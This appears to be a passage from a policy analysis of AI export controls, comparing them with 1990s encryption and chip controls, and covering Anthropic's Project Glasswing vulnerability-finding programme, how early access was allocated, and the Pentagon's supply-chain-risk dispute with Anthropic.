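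### Encryption in the 1990s

Critics of model controls often cite the American restrictions on encryption, which failed. Until the government loosened its rules, mass-market software was easy to export only if its encryption keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

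Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Programmers outside the United States could also write their own strong encryption, because the mathematics was public. In January 2000, after years of pressure from companies and lawsuits such as Bernstein's, the US government dropped most of its limits on encryption exports.

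For much of the decade, the controls left ordinary people abroad using browsers with weak encryption, though anyone who cared enough could find something stronger. Spies and criminals were more likely to look for it than shoppers, so the restriction worked best on the people the government had least reason to fear. The controls were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers discovered that many websites accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

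A short delay is easier to achieve with AI models than with ciphers. One skilled programmer could write PGP, but a frontier model takes a large team and a great many chips. Customers of a hosted model never get a copy to pass on. A good cipher can stay secure for decades, so its release abroad permanently ended the value of controlling it. A leaked AI model falls behind within a year, and the government can try again with each new generation.

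Open-weight models are the exception, because once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, the model could spread as freely as PGP did. An American restriction on comparable hosted models would then mainly have affected law-abiding customers, as the encryption rules did.

### Chips since 2022

Controls on advanced chips are a closer precedent because they concern AI and because physical goods are harder to copy. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China and worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines that make them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the policy later expanded to computing power rented over the internet.

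Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening export controls opened no lasting gap with China and pushed it to build cheaper models and give them away. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the milder argument that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

Supporters reply that the controls work where governments enforce them. The House Select Committee that studies competition with China says China has weaker chips and lagging models because its chipmaking equipment is poor, and that gaps in American policy and enforcement have kept the United States from taking fuller advantage of this weakness. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls computing power China's main chokepoint but says recent policy has drifted.

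According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Supporters of the controls can point out that China is still behind, and critics can point out that the gap is small. But the data begin after the controls did, so they can't show how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese companies had also stockpiled chips and smuggled in others, so the restrictions tested so far have been looser than those on paper.

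Beijing's choices also make it harder to measure the effect of American controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, to support domestic chipmakers. Some of China's shortage is therefore deliberate, and the lag cannot all be attributed to American controls. Chinese progress does not prove that the controls achieved nothing, either.

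Chip controls slow a competitor's work on its next model, but withholding a finished model does not. If chip controls keep Chinese developers seven months behind instead of four, each order withholding an American model can keep its capabilities from them for up to three months longer. Unless something like chip controls slows competitors, officials who extend a restriction beyond the lag are keeping the model from law-abiding foreigners after attackers have an equivalent.

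## Who gets early access, and on what grounds?

While officials keep a model off the market, only organisations that already have it can use the delay to repair their systems. In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first organisations to get early access. By late June, only organisations on the commerce secretary's list could use the company's strongest model.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to the members of Project Glasswing instead of the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

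The model had already found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic wanted the makers of widely used software to fix it before other developers released similar models without safeguards. A single fix to a browser protects everyone who installs it.

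Finding flaws proved easier than getting them patched. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects for flaws, and it publishes a running count of the results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, gives the number of flaws reported and patched in May, and Anthropic (2026) does the same for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
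| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Human checking is the slowest step. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws, and they confirmed that 94% of the ones they reviewed were real. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

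In October Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The 94% figure covers only flaws that outside firms reviewed, so it is of little use for judging unchecked reports like these.

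The table leaves out the partners' own software, where repairs seem to have gone much faster. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and that businesses using a weaker public model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Early access therefore helps most when the organisation that finds a flaw also employs the people who can fix it.

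Outsiders can't check the partners' results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the launch a "fantastic PR move" and criticised Anthropic for expecting people to trust it without the details. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could still publish how many flaws each partner has fixed.

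### Was the head start long enough?

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack within weeks of Mythos Preview, and from 27 July anyone could download Kimi K3, which had also completed it.

Suppose Anthropic reported a serious flaw to a maintainer in mid-May. Such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so users would have had the patch by early June and nearly two months to install it before Kimi K3 arrived. But the software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before the finder publishes the details. A maintainer who took the full 90 days would have finished in mid-August, after anyone could download Kimi K3. The two-week average also understates how long patching takes, since it can include only flaws that have been patched.

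VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start would also produce a low number. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing these flaws with equally serious ones that nobody found early.

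VulnCheck also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the company's dashboard listed 629. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain part of the difference. Even by the dashboard's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

### Organisations too small to choose

Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet security requirements.

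A regional hospital would never be chosen on that basis, but it still benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes software it uses, provided its staff install the updates. However, the program that a local contractor wrote for its pharmacy may never have been checked for vulnerabilities, and an attacker with a capable model could search it cheaply. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

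Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubts that organisations with few resources will benefit much, because critical infrastructure is very hard to patch. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, she also asks whether AI companies should be setting the terms of these partnerships and deciding whom to invite. The companies have a commercial interest in whom they choose. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner, and Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. JPMorganChase could search its systems for vulnerabilities before most other banks could. Both choices are sensible on grounds of risk, so outsiders can't easily tell whether business relationships also mattered.

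Choosing large suppliers first is still reasonable when time is short, because each of their repairs reaches the most people. Smaller organisations then need help installing repairs more than they need the model. It also helps when partners share their findings. Partners' first agreements with Anthropic included confidentiality terms, but in May the company let them share what they found with other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

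### From Anthropic's list to the government's

Anthropic briefed senior officials before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview, but it chose the first partners itself. The White House then blocked a planned expansion of access in the spring. When Anthropic expanded access in June, it said it had worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks. On 26 June Lutnick approved the recipients of Mythos 5 by name, and Anthropic kept consulting the government even after it no longer needed a licence.

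The published criteria became less detailed as the government's role grew. Anthropic gave the 100-million figure, although it didn't name the 150 new members or define its security requirements. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of diversion but set no test that an organisation could apply to itself. The framework under Executive Order 14409 is still unpublished.

Foreign organisations lost the most from this change. The group admitted on 2 June came from more than 15 countries, but after the June order only American organisations regained Mythos 5 at first, and only they received Mythos 5.1 in September. Nationality may indicate fairly well how likely a model is to leak to a hostile state, but it is a poor guide to who most needs to repair their software. If an American power company runs a German supplier's code, an attacker can use a flaw in that code against the American company.

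Foreign defenders have another route. OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 6 October Anthropic moved to three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. An application process is fairer than an invitation, since organisations that nobody thought to invite can apply.

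### Models on classified networks

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies get models through a separate channel. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes this channel for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Anthropic first needed a top-secret clearance for its facilities, which took 18 months of vetting. It supplies each model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test the model before anyone uses it for real work.

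After that, Anthropic can't change the model, switch it off or see what officials ask it. A foreign ministry that uses a hosted model has none of these protections. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests again. If Anthropic refused to work with the Pentagon, the Pentagon would keep its current model but get no new ones.

Anthropic cannot watch or block anything on these networks, so its limits on use exist only in the contract. The terms allowed officials to use its models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine would select and kill people without human control.

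### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree, or he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply the model without restrictions. The court later observed that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

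About an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon typically gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

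Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the written justification in a four-page memo dated three days after these announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited as a risk that the company had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

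#### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the first designation and the government-wide ban, finding that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users can't inspect. The only difference it still cited was "trust", and Lin attributed the distrust largely to Anthropic's public criticism.

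On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

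Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. These do create real dependence, and the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or limit critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. But every developer that trains its own model has this ability, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

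The choice looks stranger because OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The wording may differ in ways that matter, and OpenAI published these principles in July, months after the quarrel. Even so, restricting these uses doesn't seem to have been enough on its own to disqualify a company.

Both rulings stood in early December. Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.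 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises that defence contractors must treat the second designation as binding for now.

#### Agencies that wanted Mythos

The February ban took effect within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the personnel office blocked it, and part of the Energy Department told its teams to pause work that used it. In April, however, news reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos Preview and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which a few weeks earlier had declared Anthropic's products a danger to its systems.

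Those reports predate Mythos 5, and no public list shows which agencies have that model. Under the rulings, civilian agencies may buy it, because Lin set aside the government-wide ban and the appeals court's decision covers only defence work. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its own systems and can stop contractors from using it on defence contracts. The NSA may still test Anthropic's unreleased models under Executive Order 14409, since testing does not require a purchase. As a result, military staff may be unable to use a model that their own department's experts examine because of its unusual abilities, even though Trump told national security agencies in June to make the most advanced models widely available.

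### Risk, favour or cooperation?

Lin's findings are the best evidence that officials have based their treatment of Anthropic on their opinion of it. Some were open about their feelings. Michael, whose memo justified the ban, later defended export controls as a way to keep AI laboratories in line, and Hegseth celebrated on social media when the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon.

But Lin ruled on what Trump and the Pentagon did in February and March, not on Commerce's June order. Her findings make a hostile motive in June more plausible but don't prove it. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim against the designation it reviewed, so judges disagree even about the earlier events.

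The main evidence that officials cared about risk is how they treated OpenAI. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 12 days at the government's request, while Fable 5 was offline for 18. The reported requests about British testing and cryptography research went to both companies. Officials have also reportedly rejected or pulled back several unnamed models. An administration that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had no reason to delay Anthropic's main competitor, or to restore Mythos 5 to selected partners after two weeks.

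Anthropic suffered more than OpenAI, however, because it had to take a product away from customers who were already using it, while OpenAI postponed a launch. If Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model, as officials say, cooperation may explain the difference, rather than risk or political favour. Michael's account, in which the controls followed directly from the refusal, fits this explanation best.

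Cooperation can matter to safety because officials have less to fear from a developer that fixes problems quickly. But it can also mean giving officials whatever they ask for, including things unrelated to the danger. Public evidence suggests that both companies faced restrictions because their models were powerful, and that Anthropic faced harsher ones at least partly because it had refused officials' demands. It is unknown how much the Pentagon dispute contributed to the harsher treatment.

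There is no comparable evidence that officials chose the trusted partners out of political favour, but there is also no complete public list of partners to check.

### What records would settle it

The first question is whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request on 12 June. Dated messages between Anthropic and the government would show what officials asked for, what they told the company about the jailbreak and how long the company had to answer.

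Commerce probably also has CAISI's test results for Fable 5. If officials ran the same tests on GPT-5.5 and it did equally well, they would need another reason for leaving it online. Any correspondence between Commerce and the Pentagon before the order would help show whether the earlier dispute influenced it. A list of the models that officials have rejected or delayed, with developers, dates and reasons, would show whether Anthropic's experience was unusual.

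Anyone checking how trusted partners were chosen would need to see which organisations applied and were refused, as well as which were admitted. If two power companies serve similar numbers of people and have similar security, but only one was admitted, officials should record why in the file. They could show the sensitive parts to an inspector general or a congressional committee in private.

The Pentagon case shows how useful such records can be. Michael's full memo became public because Anthropic sued, and its date showed that the president and defense secretary had acted before the Pentagon wrote down its reasons. The lawsuit over the June order ended before any court ruled on Commerce's reasons.
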